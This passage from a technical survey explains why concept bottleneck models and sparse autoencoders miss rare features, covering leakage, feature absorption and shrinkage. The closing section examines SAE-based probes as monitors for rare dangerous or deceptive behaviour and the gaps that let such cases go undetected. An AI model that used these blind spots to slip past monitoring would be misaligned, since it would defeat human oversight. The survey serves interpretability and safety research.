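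A concept bottleneck model with leakage may recognize a rare disease whose signs are missing from its concept list, because its values for the listed concepts also carry information about those signs. Removing the leakage makes the explanations more trustworthy, but it may also make the model miss that disease.

### Distillation and side channels

Distillation is one of two main ways to recover the accuracy a bottleneck loses. Engineers first train an unrestricted classifier, then train the bottleneck both to match that classifier's scores for every class and to predict the correct label. Tapli and colleagues used this to raise accuracy on the 100 ImageNet classes from 82.3% to 85.5%, compared with 91.3% for the unrestricted classifier. On Places365, a set of scene photographs, accuracy rose from 33.6% to 35.4%, still far below the unrestricted classifier's 47.3%.

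Distillation adds nothing to the model that a reader can't name, so in principle the model stays just as readable. But the final layer may learn to use concepts as a code for what the unrestricted classifier detects, and Tapli and colleagues say that distilled models still need checking for leakage. Distillation probably has limited benefit for rare concepts. As they describe it, it changes only the final layer, so it can't add a concept that is missing from the list or teach the concept network to recognize one.

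A side channel can supply the missing information through an extra set of numbers that goes from the image to the final prediction without passing through the concepts. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, note that such models can often match the accuracy of an ordinary network whatever concepts they use. However, nobody knows what the extra numbers mean. In the extreme case, the model ignores its concepts, so they don't explain its prediction.

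Debot and Marra measure how much a model relies on its side channel by replacing the channel with a value that doesn't depend on the image and counting how often the prediction stays the same. Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on the side channel, sometimes even when the concepts were sufficient for the task. They then added a penalty for differences between predictions made with and without the side channel. On CelebA, one model that predicts whether a person is young relied mostly on the side channel without the penalty and on concepts such as grey hair with it. Its accuracy fell only from 84.94% to 84.75%.

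The score is an average, so it can be high even when rare cases depend on the side channel. If 1% of patients have a disease whose signs are not on the concept list, a model could use the side channel only for those patients and still score 99%. It would offer no real explanation for the patients whose diagnoses most need checking.

The penalty itself should do fairly little harm in such cases. Unlike a weight penalty, it applies only to images where the side channel changes the prediction. If the side channel changes the prediction on a share $p$ of images, both the benefit and the penalty are proportional to $p$, so rarity alone does not change whether using the side channel lowers the training loss.

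## Sparse autoencoders and rare features

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) miss many rare features. The main reasons seem to be that an SAE has a limited number of latents and that training improves rarely active latents slowly. The sparsity penalty seems to matter less, because it also applies only to inputs on which a latent is active.

An SAE processes one activation vector at a time, such as the 2,304 numbers that pass through a layer of the small language model Gemma-2-2B when it reads a token. The encoder turns this vector $x$ into $N$ latent values $\hat f$, and the decoder builds the approximation $\hat x$ from them:

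$$\hat f=\sigma(W_e x+b_e),\qquad \hat x=W_d\hat f+b_d$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function that sets low values to zero, and each column of $W_d$ is the direction that one latent adds to the approximation. Training minimizes the average over all inputs of

$$\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\,S(\hat f)$$

where $S$ is the L1 norm of the latents or their L0.

### Which features get a latent

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, ask how an SAE should divide its $N$ latents among the features in its data to make the loss as low as possible. In their simplest case, a feature is present on a share $p$ of inputs, always with a strength of 1. If the SAE has no latent for it, the squared error is 1 whenever the feature is present, which adds $p$ to the average loss. If the SAE has a latent for it, the reconstruction is perfect and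 the penalty is $\lambda$ on those same inputs, which adds $p\lambda$. The latent therefore saves

$$p-p\lambda=p(1-\lambda)$$

The saving grows with $p$, so the best use of $N$ latents is to give one to each of the $N$ most frequent features. Take three features and $\lambda$ = 0.1:

| Feature | Frequency $p$ | Loss without a latent | Loss with a latent | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
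| B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.009 |
| C | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.000001 | 0.000009 |

An SAE with two latents does best by covering A and B, for a total loss of 0.05101. A third latent, for C, would lower the total by 0.000009. Moving B's latent to C would raise the two-latent total to 0.060001.

The penalty is not the reason C is excluded, since a latent for C lowers the loss whenever $\lambda<1$, the same condition as for A. As with the side-channel penalty in concept bottleneck models, $p$ cancels because the penalty and the gain are both proportional to it. An activation penalty does remove weak features. With an L0 penalty, a latent for a feature of strength $a$ instead of 1 lowers the loss only if $a^2>\lambda$, whether the feature is common or rare.

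A weight penalty would affect C differently. Suppose the objective also included a penalty of 0.001 for every latent in the dictionary, active or not. A latent would then be worth keeping only if $p(1-\lambda)>0.001$, so A and B would keep their latents but C would not, even in an SAE with no limit on the number of latents. The unscaled lasso has the same kind of threshold. Fixing the number of latents has much the same effect, because C can then get a latent only if another feature loses one. With two latents and equally strong features, C would have to be present on more than 1% of inputs to displace B.

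Some newer SAEs replace the sparsity penalty weighted by $\lambda$ with a cap of $k$ active latents, which also applies to one input at a time. A rare feature competes for one of the $k$ places only with the other features present on that input, and whether it gets one depends on their relative strength.

The argument assumes that every latent serves one feature, that the features' directions are at right angles, and that training finds the best allocation. As Michaud and colleagues acknowledge, features in real networks overlap, and a latent for one feature can also encode part of another. This can produce latents that fail to fire on some inputs, which is a separate problem from having no latent. With an L1 penalty, the SAE would also do slightly better by activating each latent a little too weakly, but this adjustment is also proportional to $p$.

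The argument also gives a rough idea of how large an SAE must be. Suppose the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, an SAE needs 100 times as many latents to reach features that are 1,000 times rarer.

### Common features that use many latents

Rare features can get even fewer latents if a common feature has more than one dimension. A network might represent the day of the week as a point on a circle. Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling as they added latents, up to several dozen. Each latent covered a narrower arc, so fewer latents had to be active at once.

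Suppose such a circle is present on half of all inputs and the loss on it is $1/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ latents. The 101st latent would lower the average loss by about 0.00025. With $\lambda$ = 0.1, a simple on-or-off feature would have to be present on about 0.03% of inputs for a latent representing it to lower the average loss as much. Rarer features would not get a latent until the circle had even more.

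More generally, Michaud and colleagues let the loss on a feature fall as $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the number of features with at least one latent grows more slowly than the number of latents, so a larger SAE uses a smaller share of its latents for new features. In one simulation, the most common feature had a loss curve of this form and all the others were simple. An SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, and nearly all the remaining latents went to the most common one.

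This probably doesn't happen in practice. The loss kept falling as latents were added only when every point was the same distance from the centre. When the distance varied, as it would if a feature can be weak or strong, about two latents per dimension were enough. Michaud and colleagues also examined Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 language models. They found few latents pointing in almost the same direction, whereas there would be many if thousands of latents shared one feature. They found more latents with near neighbours in an image classifier, but these may have been duplicates.

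They leave the question open, partly because nobody knows the true $\alpha$. They suggest a value of 0.5 to 0.7, based on how often Gemma Scope's latents are active. But those frequencies fell roughly as rank to the power −0.57 to −0.74, and the power in their formula is $-(1+\alpha)$. That would make $\alpha$ negative, which seems to favour the harmless case.

### London boroughs and street corners

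The best-known evidence from a real language model comes from an SAE with 34 million latents that Anthropic researchers trained on Claude 3 Sonnet's activations in 2024. The model could list every London borough when asked, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them, according to *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025). *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) adds that there were latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods but none for smaller places such as coffee shops or street intersections.

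Michaud and colleagues report that the Anthropic study also found that SAEs learn concepts roughly in order of frequency, as the allocation argument predicts. Muhamed and colleagues cite the study's estimate that a concept found once in a billion tokens might need an SAE with a billion latents. This also follows from the argument if concept frequencies, from most to least common, are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, because a concept half as common then has twice the rank.

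The borough figure is weaker evidence than it might seem, because a model can know a fact without representing it as a separate direction in the layer the SAE describes, and researchers can overlook a latent that exists. Adding latents might not be enough to capture rare concepts. Google trained the larger Gemma Scope SAEs on 8 billion tokens. A concept found once in a billion tokens would appear about eight times in that data, so even an SAE with a spare latent for it would have very few examples to learn from.

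### Artificial data with known features

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so nobody can count the ones an SAE misses. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) avoids this problem by generating artificial activations from 16,384 known features. Each activation is a sum of a few of these features in a 768-dimensional space, so the features' directions overlap. The most common feature is present in about 40% of activations and the rarest in about 0.05%. Some features are correlated, and some appear only together with a broader one, as "golden retriever" implies "dog".

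They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, reasoning that the same is true of SAEs for language models. They then used F1 to measure how well each latent detected its closest feature. The best design averaged about 0.88, while probes trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features.

Even 0.88 is too favorable, because it leaves out features that match no latent. With 4,096 latents, at least three quarters of the features can't have their own latent. A shortage of examples can't explain much of this, since even the rarest feature appeared about 100,000 times in the 200 million training samples.

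Features without their own latent can also distort the existing latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that an SAE with too few latents can reduce its squared error by using one latent for a mixture of features. If a rare feature usually occurs with a common one, the common feature's latent may partly represent both. Someone who names that latent after the common feature will slightly misunderstand what it does and still be unable to tell when the rare feature is present.

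### Learning rare features faster

According to the allocation argument, an SAE with one latent for every feature should find them all. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the same artificial data with 16,384 latents. The table gives average F1 for all features and for the rarest quarter, and the number of latents never active in testing. Each figure is the mean of three runs.

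| Type of SAE | F1, all features | F1, rarest quarter | Latents never active |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 0.326 | 0.187 | 8,092 |
| BatchTopK | 0.445 | 0.298 | 1,672 |
| Matryoshka | 0.546 | 0.405 | 5,159 |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.641 | 0.524 | 149 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.783 | 0.824 | 2 |
| BeFOND (new method) | 0.970 | 0.952 | 0.3 |

The first four designs had enough latents for every feature but still did worse on the rarest quarter of features than on average, so training evidently did not find the best allocation of latents. The oldest of the four, the one with the L1 penalty, did best, which also suggests that this penalty is not the main obstacle.

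Vafaii and colleagues trace much of the problem to the speed of learning. Training adjusts a latent's direction using the average error over all inputs, and a feature present on a share $p$ of them contributes to that average only on those inputs. With ordinary gradient descent at learning rate $\eta$, the error in an isolated latent's direction after time $t$ is proportional to

$$e^{-\eta p t}$$

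In the artificial data, the most common feature is about 800 times as frequent as the rarest, so its latent improves about 800 times as fast. Most SAEs use Adam, an optimizer that rescales each update by the typical size of recent gradients. Vafaii and colleagues calculate that this narrows the gap, but that the most common feature's latent still improves at least √800, or about 28, times as fast.

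BeFOND removes $p$ from the exponent. For an isolated feature, this amounts to dividing each update by the feature's frequency. With many features, the method multiplies the update by the inverse of a matrix that records how often latents are active, alone and together. Every feature's error then shrinks as $e^{-\eta t}$. Vafaii and colleagues prove this for a single step of training in which the latent values stay fixed and the recorded frequencies match the actual ones.

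BeFOND also updates its latent values repeatedly instead of encoding each input in one pass, so a latent that already accounts for part of the input can suppress overlapping alternatives. The full version reached an F1 of 0.280 on the rarest quarter after 1,000 updates, while two versions with ordinary gradient learning still scored lower after 100,000. This gives some idea of how much the learning rule contributes, but the researchers tuned each version separately, so other settings differed too.

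Matching pursuit also does well on rare features, without a corrected learning speed. It scored higher on the rarest quarter than on all features. It selects latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. Retuning the standard designs also helped a great deal, mainly through measures that keep latents in use. In single runs, scores on the rarest quarter rose to 0.585 for BatchTopK, 0.729 for JumpReLU and 0.846 for Matryoshka. Some of the poor scores in the table therefore reflect training choices that engineers can change.

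The correction probably has a drawback when examples are scarce. Like variance scaling in the lasso, it may let through much more noise. Even the rarest feature in this data has many examples, so the experiment would hardly reveal this problem, but it might appear for a feature with eight examples.

BeFOND also did better than the standard designs on real activations from Gemma-2-2B. With 524,288 latents, the single best latent for each task averaged 78.9% accuracy across 113 classification tasks, compared with 77.4% for the best standard design trained on the same amount of text. But this average doesn't separate rare concepts from common ones, so the evidence about rare features is still limited to artificial data.

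### Making rare features common

If an SAE leaves out whatever is rare in its training data, engineers can change the data. Muhamed and colleagues did this to train what they call Specialized SAEs. They started with about 9,200 tokens from physics papers and used them to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of related text from a large collection of web pages. They then trained an existing SAE further on the retrieved text. Searching by meaning worked better than searching by keyword, especially when they tested the SAE on a different kind of physics text.

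In the allocation argument, retrieval raises $p$. If a concept occurs once in a million tokens of general text but once in a thousand tokens of retrieved text, a latent for it saves a thousand times as much. To check whether rare concepts had gained latents, Muhamed and colleagues listed the ten tokens that each latent promotes most strongly in the language model's output. They counted how many tokens in physics papers appeared on at least one list. The specialized SAE covered a much larger share of the rare tokens than an SAE trained further on general text. This evidence is indirect, because a latent can promote a word without representing the concept behind it.

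They also changed the objective. The tilted loss replaces the average of the losses $L_i$ on $n$ examples with

$$\frac{1}{t}\log\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{\,t L_i}\right)$$

This is the ordinary average when $t$ is close to zero, and it approaches the loss on the worst example as $t$ grows. Suppose 999 examples have a loss of 0.1 and one has a loss of 1.1. That one example has 0.1% of the influence on the next update in the ordinary average, and 96% with $t=10$.

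On a very small language model trained on children's stories, the tilted loss reduced the largest errors and the errors on rare tokens, but slightly raised the average error. Muhamed and colleagues report that latents trained this way cover more concepts but allow less precise control over any one of them. They recommend the method for detecting harmful behaviour, where missing a case matters more. However, a high loss doesn't prove that an example is important. The worst-fitted examples are likely to include garbled text as well as rare concepts, as in Feldman's argument about memorization.

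Muhamed and colleagues also tested whether specialized SAEs are more useful in practice. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could succeed by recognizing gender. They then used an SAE to find latents related to gender and switched them off. On a balanced set of biographies, the classifier's worst-group accuracy was 24.4% before this edit. The table shows this accuracy after the edit and after some further training.

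| SAE used for the edit | After the edit | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| General, 32,768 latents | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialized, 32,768 latents | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, cut to 4,096 latents | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Specialized, cut to 4,096 latents | 78.8% | 88.5% |

With the full-sized SAEs, the 12.5-point advantage shrinks to half a point after further training. It remains large when the SAEs have only an eighth as many latents, which fits the idea that the choice of data matters most when latents are scarce. But Muhamed and colleagues made the smaller SAE by keeping the first 4,096 latents and discarding the rest, so the discarded latents were arbitrary rather than the ones that represent rare features. The general SAEs also received no extra training in this experiment, which may account for part of the difference. Gender is also a common concept in biographies. The results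 show that specialized training can make an SAE more useful for editing a classifier, but they provide little direct evidence about rare features.

O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs entirely on medical text, about 50 million tokens of exam questions and research summaries. These SAEs explained 15% to 20% more of the variance in Gemma 2's activations than Gemma Scope SAEs of similar size. Some latents responded to specific subjects such as infectious mononucleosis, while many of the Gemma Scope latents shown responded to ordinary words such as "often", "a" and "an". The medical text had a uniform format, though, so part of the improvement may come from training the SAEs on less varied text.

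The same approach matters for safety. O'Neill and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kissane and others, in which SAEs trained on pretraining text had no latents for refusing a request, while SAEs trained on chat data did. Refusals are rare in pretraining text but common in chats with an AI assistant. Someone who relied on the SAEs trained on pretraining text could have concluded that the model had no refusal feature.

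All these methods require knowing which domain to look in. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) tests a way of selecting data without that knowledge. The method repeatedly picks the activation in each batch that is farthest from those already chosen. A language model described the resulting latents more accurately than those from random selection in 79% of comparisons, but reconstruction was generally worse. The selected activations were also up to 29% larger than average, so the method may favour strong features more than rare ones.

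### Why the usual scores barely change

Researchers often judge an SAE by its reconstruction error, which is almost unaffected by C's absence. In the three-feature example, C accounts for 0.002% of the total squared error that an SAE with no latents would make.

The other common score is recovered language-model loss. To compute it, researchers replace a layer's activations with the SAE's approximation and measure how well the language model still predicts text:

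$$1-\frac{\text{loss with the SAE}-\text{normal loss}}{\text{loss with the layer zeroed}-\text{normal loss}}$$

A perfect SAE scores 100%, and one that always outputs zeros scores 0%. Suppose the loss is 2 normally and 12 with the layer zeroed. Suppose C is present on one token in 100,000, and leaving C out raises the loss on each of those tokens by 5, which is a severe failure. The average loss rises by 0.00005, and the score falls from 100% to 99.9995%.

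Many missing features together could noticeably add to an SAE's error, depending on how quickly frequency falls from common features to rare ones. Suppose there are 100 million equally strong features and an SAE has latents for the million most common. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature is proportional to $i^{-1.5}$, the 99 million missing features account for only 0.07% of all the times a feature is present. If it is proportional to $1/i$, they account for 24%. Real SAEs leave noticeable errors. O'Neill and colleagues cite evidence that a linear function of the original activations can predict much of this error, which suggests that part of it comes from features the SAE never learned. However, researchers can't identify those features from the size of the error.

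SAEs that are worse at identifying features can still reconstruct well. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests with 4,096 latents, matching pursuit explained the most variance of any design but did poorly at recovering the true features. When they put the features into fewer dimensions, so that the feature directions overlapped more, matching pursuit explained even more variance but recovered the features less well. Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best, though they reconstructed poorly. Matching pursuit's strong results on the rarest quarter of features came from an SAE with a latent for every feature, so they may not carry over to the more realistic case of fewer latents than features.

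Ghosh and colleagues found a similar discrepancy in Gemma-2-2B. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on different amounts of data and compared each with one trained on 500 million tokens. In one setting, recovered loss was 97.9% with 5 million tokens, 98.5% with 50 million and 98.7% with 500 million. But only 2% of latents closely matched one in the 500-million-token SAE when training used 5 million tokens, and 29% when it used 50 million. An engineer who looked only at recovered loss might have stopped training after 5 million tokens.

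These matches measure whether a latent is reproducible, not whether it represents something rare. SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points learn substantially different latents, so some of the mismatches may be unrelated to the amount of data. Sorting the latents by how often they are active would show whether the rarely active ones take the most data to learn.

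## Sparse autoencoder latents that fail to fire

Even when an SAE has a latent for a feature, that latent can stay at zero on some inputs that contain the feature. The sparsity penalty directly causes these failures to fire, though it seemed to be only a minor cause of missing latents. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) called this problem feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*.

Their main example comes from a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents. One latent fires on words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It doesn't fire on "short", although a probe on the original activations identifies the word's first letter. A latent for variants of "short" fires instead. Its direction overlaps with the probe's "starts with S" direction only about a fifth as much as the main latent's does, but it activates about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of S information.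 Switching it off made the language model much less likely to answer "S". After the researchers removed the S component from its direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. The SAE therefore still encodes the word's first letter, but in a different latent from the one a reader would check.

### Why the penalty rewards the exception

Suppose 25% of inputs start with S, and 5% of all inputs are the word "short". "Starts with S" and "short" are features of strength 1, at right angles to each other. An SAE could give each feature its own latent and activate both on "short". It could also give the "short" latent a direction halfway between the two features, so that this latent alone reproduces the word when it activates at $\sqrt{2}\approx1.41$. To keep the S latent at zero on "short", the encoder subtracts the strength of the "short" feature from the strength of "starts with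 S", which leaves 1 − 1 = 0.

| Input | Share | Separate latents | With absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other S-words | 20% | S at 1 | S at 1 |
| "short" | 5% | S at 1, "short" at 1 | "short" at 1.41 |
| Average L1 | | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Average L0 | | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Both solutions reconstruct every input perfectly, so even a tiny penalty favours absorption. Chanin and colleagues prove that the penalty falls steadily as the specific latent takes over more of the general feature. Their proof lets the latent's direction grow longer, which exaggerates the reduction, but the penalty also falls in the table, where the length stays at 1. In a toy experiment, they used an L1 penalty with a coefficient of only 0.00003. The SAE learned four independent features correctly, but when one feature occurred only alongside another, its latent absorbed the more general feature. The same happened with a version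 of TopK, because each latent left at zero allows another to fire.

The saving is about $0.59\lambda p$, where $p$ is the frequency of "short", so it is positive however rare the word is. But a very rare word usually has no latent of its own, so there is no word-specific latent to take over the S information.

Absorption can also be partial. In another toy experiment, the general feature varied in strength. Its latent activated at 0.22 instead of 1 on a typical input that also contained the specific feature, and at zero when the general feature was somewhat weaker. In a third experiment, the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, and the general latent still dropped to 0.67 when both were present.

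People usually work out what a latent means from the inputs that activate it most strongly. For the S latent, those would all be S-words, but "short" would not be among them. Exceptions like this are hard to guess because they depend on which latents an SAE contains. The letters with the most absorption varied widely between SAEs.

### The first-letter experiments

Chanin and colleagues tested Gemma-2-2B using Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and trained their own SAEs on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. They counted a word as absorbed if the probe identified its first letter, all the main latents for that letter stayed at zero, and one other latent, partly aligned with the probe, had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. The absorption rate is the share of the probe's correct answers that meet these conditions. It is probably an underestimate because it leaves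 out partial absorption and absorption by several latents at once.

Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested. The rate rose with the number of latents and fell as L0 increased. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for 36 SAEs, using a similar definition of absorption. In TopK SAEs with 65,000 latents, the average rate over the 26 letters was 22% to 32% at an L0 of 20 to 40. No TopK SAE with an L0 of 160 or more exceeded 2.4%.

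The next table shows results for each letter's main latent, averaged over letters. Precision is the share of the latent's activating tokens that start with its letter.

| TopK SAE | Letter's tokens where only a more specific latent fires | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 latents, L0 40 | 2% | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| 65,000 latents, L0 40 | 35% | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| 65,000 latents, L0 160 | 4% | 0.42 | 0.55 |
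| 65,000 latents, L0 640 | 0% | 0.16 | 0.19 |

Widening the SAE at the same L0 raised the share in the second column from 2% to 35%, presumably because a wider SAE has latents for many more individual words. The SAE with the most absorption also had the most precise letter latents, so someone who checked only the tokens that activate a latent would have preferred that SAE. Raising L0 removed the exceptions but created false positives: at an L0 of 640, the main latent for one letter fired on at least half of the tokens for each of about nine letters.

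### Misses with other causes

Some latents miss tokens for reasons other than absorption. For each letter, Zhang and colleagues also took the most selective latent that fires on at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter. Across all the SAEs, absorption accounted for only 19% of the tokens these latents missed. The missed tokens were mostly non-English words whose first letter the language model itself encodes weakly, such as Indonesian verbs beginning with "ber". But in TopK SAEs with at least 16,000 latents and an L0 of 80 or less, absorption accounted for 50% to 71% of the main latents' misses.

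The weakly encoded words seem closer to the usual worry about rare cases than "short" does, because they are unusual members of a common category and their signal is already faint before it reaches the SAE.

Zhang and colleagues also question whether absorption requires one feature to imply another. In one SAE, the S latent missed 486 tokens because of absorption, and a latent for the letters "st" accounted for 306 of them. Only 56% of the tokens that activate the "st" latent start with S (others include "isStatic"), so overlap between two features is apparently enough. The researchers add that none of the 7,067 absorbing latents they found fires mainly where the absorbed latent also fires. This second point is weak evidence, because absorption by definition means that the general latent doesn't fire where the specific one fires in its place.

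### Weak signals under an L1 penalty

An L1 penalty also makes latents activate too weakly. Suppose a feature has strength $s$ and its latent activates at $a$. Training minimizes

$$(s-a)^2+\lambda a$$

which gives $a=s-\lambda/2$, or zero if $s$ is below $\lambda/2$. This is the same soft-thresholding that the lasso applies to coefficients. With $\lambda=0.2$, a feature of strength 1 loses a tenth of its activation, one of strength 0.15 loses two thirds, and one of strength 0.1 disappears. An alarm set to go off above 0.1 would have caught the feature of strength 0.15 without the penalty but misses it with the penalty.

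Lowering the alarm's threshold by $\lambda/2$ would fix this for any latent that still fires, but nothing can recover a signal that has reached zero. The formula doesn't contain the feature's frequency, so it predicts equal shrinkage for rare and common features of the same strength. In Pythia-70m, a small language model, however, frequent features shrank more, even after controlling for strength, judging by how much each latent scaled back up when training continued without the penalty. Rarity itself therefore doesn't seem to make shrinkage worse, but shrinkage can still be a problem for rare cases with weak signals, such as the Indonesian verbs.

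### Too few active latents

If L0 is too low, an SAE can learn the wrong directions for its latents. Suppose there are two features of strength 1, A and B, and the SAE can use only one latent per input. B occurs alone on 10% of inputs and together with A on another 10%. With the correct directions, the SAE reconstructs only one of the two features when both are present, so its average squared error is 0.10. Tilting B's latent so that it contains 0.62 units of A for every unit of B lowers the average error to 0.04, but the reconstruction then wrongly includes some of A whenever B occurs alone.

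Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, trained SAEs on artificial data with 50 features, of which 11 were present on average. At an L0 of 5, a trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the correct directions. In a smaller example, an SAE that started with the correct directions moved away from them during training. Latents also acquired negative amounts of features that rarely occur alongside their own, which could make a detector less sensitive when one of those features is present.

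Every latent was damaged to some extent, but the latents of frequent features were damaged most. On Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.2 1B, probes that use a few latents worked best at an L0 of around 200, whereas many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. On the artificial data, the SAE still learned the right features when L0 started too high and later fell to the correct value, but it never fully recovered when L0 started too low.

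A single L0 may not suit every feature. Chanin and colleagues found that single latents identified first letters best at an L0 of roughly 25 to 100, and identified rare letters such as Z best at the lowest L0 tested.

### What the newer designs fix

| Design | How it limits activity | Shrinkage | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | L1 penalty on activations | Yes | Yes |
| Gated | Penalizes the decision to activate a latent, and sets its strength separately | Mostly removed | Remains |
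| JumpReLU | Sets values below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged | Removed | Remains |
| TopK | Keeps the $k$ largest values, with no penalty | Removed | Remains |
| Nested (Matryoshka) | Also makes smaller sets of latents reconstruct the input on their own | Removed if built on TopK | Greatly reduced |

Even without shrinkage, a weak signal can fail to activate a latent because it falls below a JumpReLU threshold or outside the $k$ largest values.

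According to *SAEBench* (2025), all the newer designs had less absorption than the standard one. Zhang and colleagues found at most 7.8% absorption in standard SAEs, but those with a low L0 often had no proper letter latent whose information another latent could absorb. In *AbsTopK* (2025), JumpReLU and TopK had similar absorption scores, 0.25 and 0.24, on one layer of Gemma-2-2B.

The nested design changes the incentive. In the example with "short", suppose the S latent must also reconstruct the input without the "short" latent's help. Not firing would then raise the squared error from 1 to 2, which far outweighs a small saving in the penalty. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that widening SAEs from 4,000 to 65,000 latents worsened absorption for every design tested except the nested one. *SAEBench* reports that the nested design's advantage on several measures often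 disappears at an L0 above 200.

In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared four designs over five training runs each on Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 100. The average absorption rate was 19.1% for BatchTopK, 8.2% for OrtSAE, which discourages latents from having similar directions, and 3.6% for the nested design. Their own method averaged 6.6%. It adds a penalty, calculated over a whole batch of inputs, that discourages spreading one feature over several similar latents. They favour it partly because the nested design reconstructs less well, but the difference was small in this test (a score of 0.960 against 0.963). Absorption depends on the language model too. On one layer of Qwen3-8B, it was below 1% for all four designs.

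No design in the table reliably fixes an L0 that is too low, because minimizing reconstruction error itself favors mixing features. JumpReLU may make an L0 that is too low less likely, since in the artificial data it settled near the correct L0 across a wide range of penalty strengths. On Gemma-2-2B, however, it did as badly as BatchTopK when L0 was low.

### Rare letters and rare exceptions

Jin and colleagues also tested whether absorption is worse for rare features. They compared the frequency of each of the 26 letter features with its absorption rate in a BatchTopK SAE. The rank correlation was 0.403 (p = 0.041), so absorption tended to be slightly higher for common letters. The ordinary correlation was 0.301 and not statistically significant. Rare letters such as Q, J and X had absorption rates below 10%.

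With only 26 letters, the true rank correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.68. The result is still good evidence against rare letters being affected much more. A likely explanation is that a common letter starts more words frequent enough to have their own latents, and each of these latents can absorb some of the letter's information.

But this analysis measures how common the letter is, so it can't show whether the S latent misses rare S-words more often than common ones. The toy model suggests that the rarest words are fairly safe from absorption, since they have no latents of their own. If the same holds for a latent that represents deception in general, absorption would first make it miss common kinds of deception. A wider SAE would then extend the problem to rarer kinds by giving them latents too.

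An absorbed case still activates a more specific latent, so a monitor could catch it by watching the specific latents too, but there may be many of them. In the TopK SAE with 65,000 latents and an L0 of 40, Zhang and colleagues counted about 79 absorbing latents per letter, of which 26 were needed to cover half of the absorbed tokens.

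## Sparse autoencoders as detectors of rare dangerous behaviour

Suppose a company runs a detector on a million conversations with its AI model, and 10 of them are dangerous. The detector has a recall of 90% and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless conversations. It finds 9 of the 10 dangerous conversations but also flags about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged conversations is dangerous.

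| Detector | Dangerous conversations found | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% recall | 9 | 1,000 | 99.8999% |
| 50% recall | 5 | 1,000 | 99.8995% |
| Never raises an alarm | 0 | 0 | 99.9990% |

If recall falls to 50%, the company misses four more dangerous conversations, but accuracy falls by only 0.0004 percentage points. A detector that never raises an alarm would be more accurate than this one at either level of recall.

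Researchers therefore usually compare detectors by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC doesn't depend on how rare dangerous examples are, but it can be high even when a detector misses many of them. Suppose five of the ten dangerous conversations score above every harmless one, and each of the other five scores above 99.8% of them. The AUC is 0.999, but about 2,000 harmless conversations outscore those last five, so a company that can tolerate only 1,000 false alarms will miss all five of them.

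Many detectors that use a model's activations are probes. A dense probe takes the activations themselves as input, while a sparse probe takes SAE latents, usually a small selection of them. A sparse probe can't use a latent that the SAE never learned, or one that fails to fire because of absorption. But it has fewer inputs, so it might rely less on accidental patterns in its training data and work better on new kinds of dangerous behaviour.

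### Harmful intent at Google DeepMind

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this idea on Gemma 2 9B by trying to detect prompts in which the user wants to do harm. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts, some of which used known tricks for getting past a model's refusals. They tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from different collections, with different tricks. Some of the test prompts contained harmful text but asked for something harmless, such as repeating the text in capital letters.

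The dense probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and at least 0.999 on new kinds. No single SAE latent could separate the two classes, even in the training data. Probes with about 20 latents could, and they also did well on held-out prompts of the same kinds. On the new kinds they did distinctly worse than the dense probe, though the researchers had expected them to do better. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

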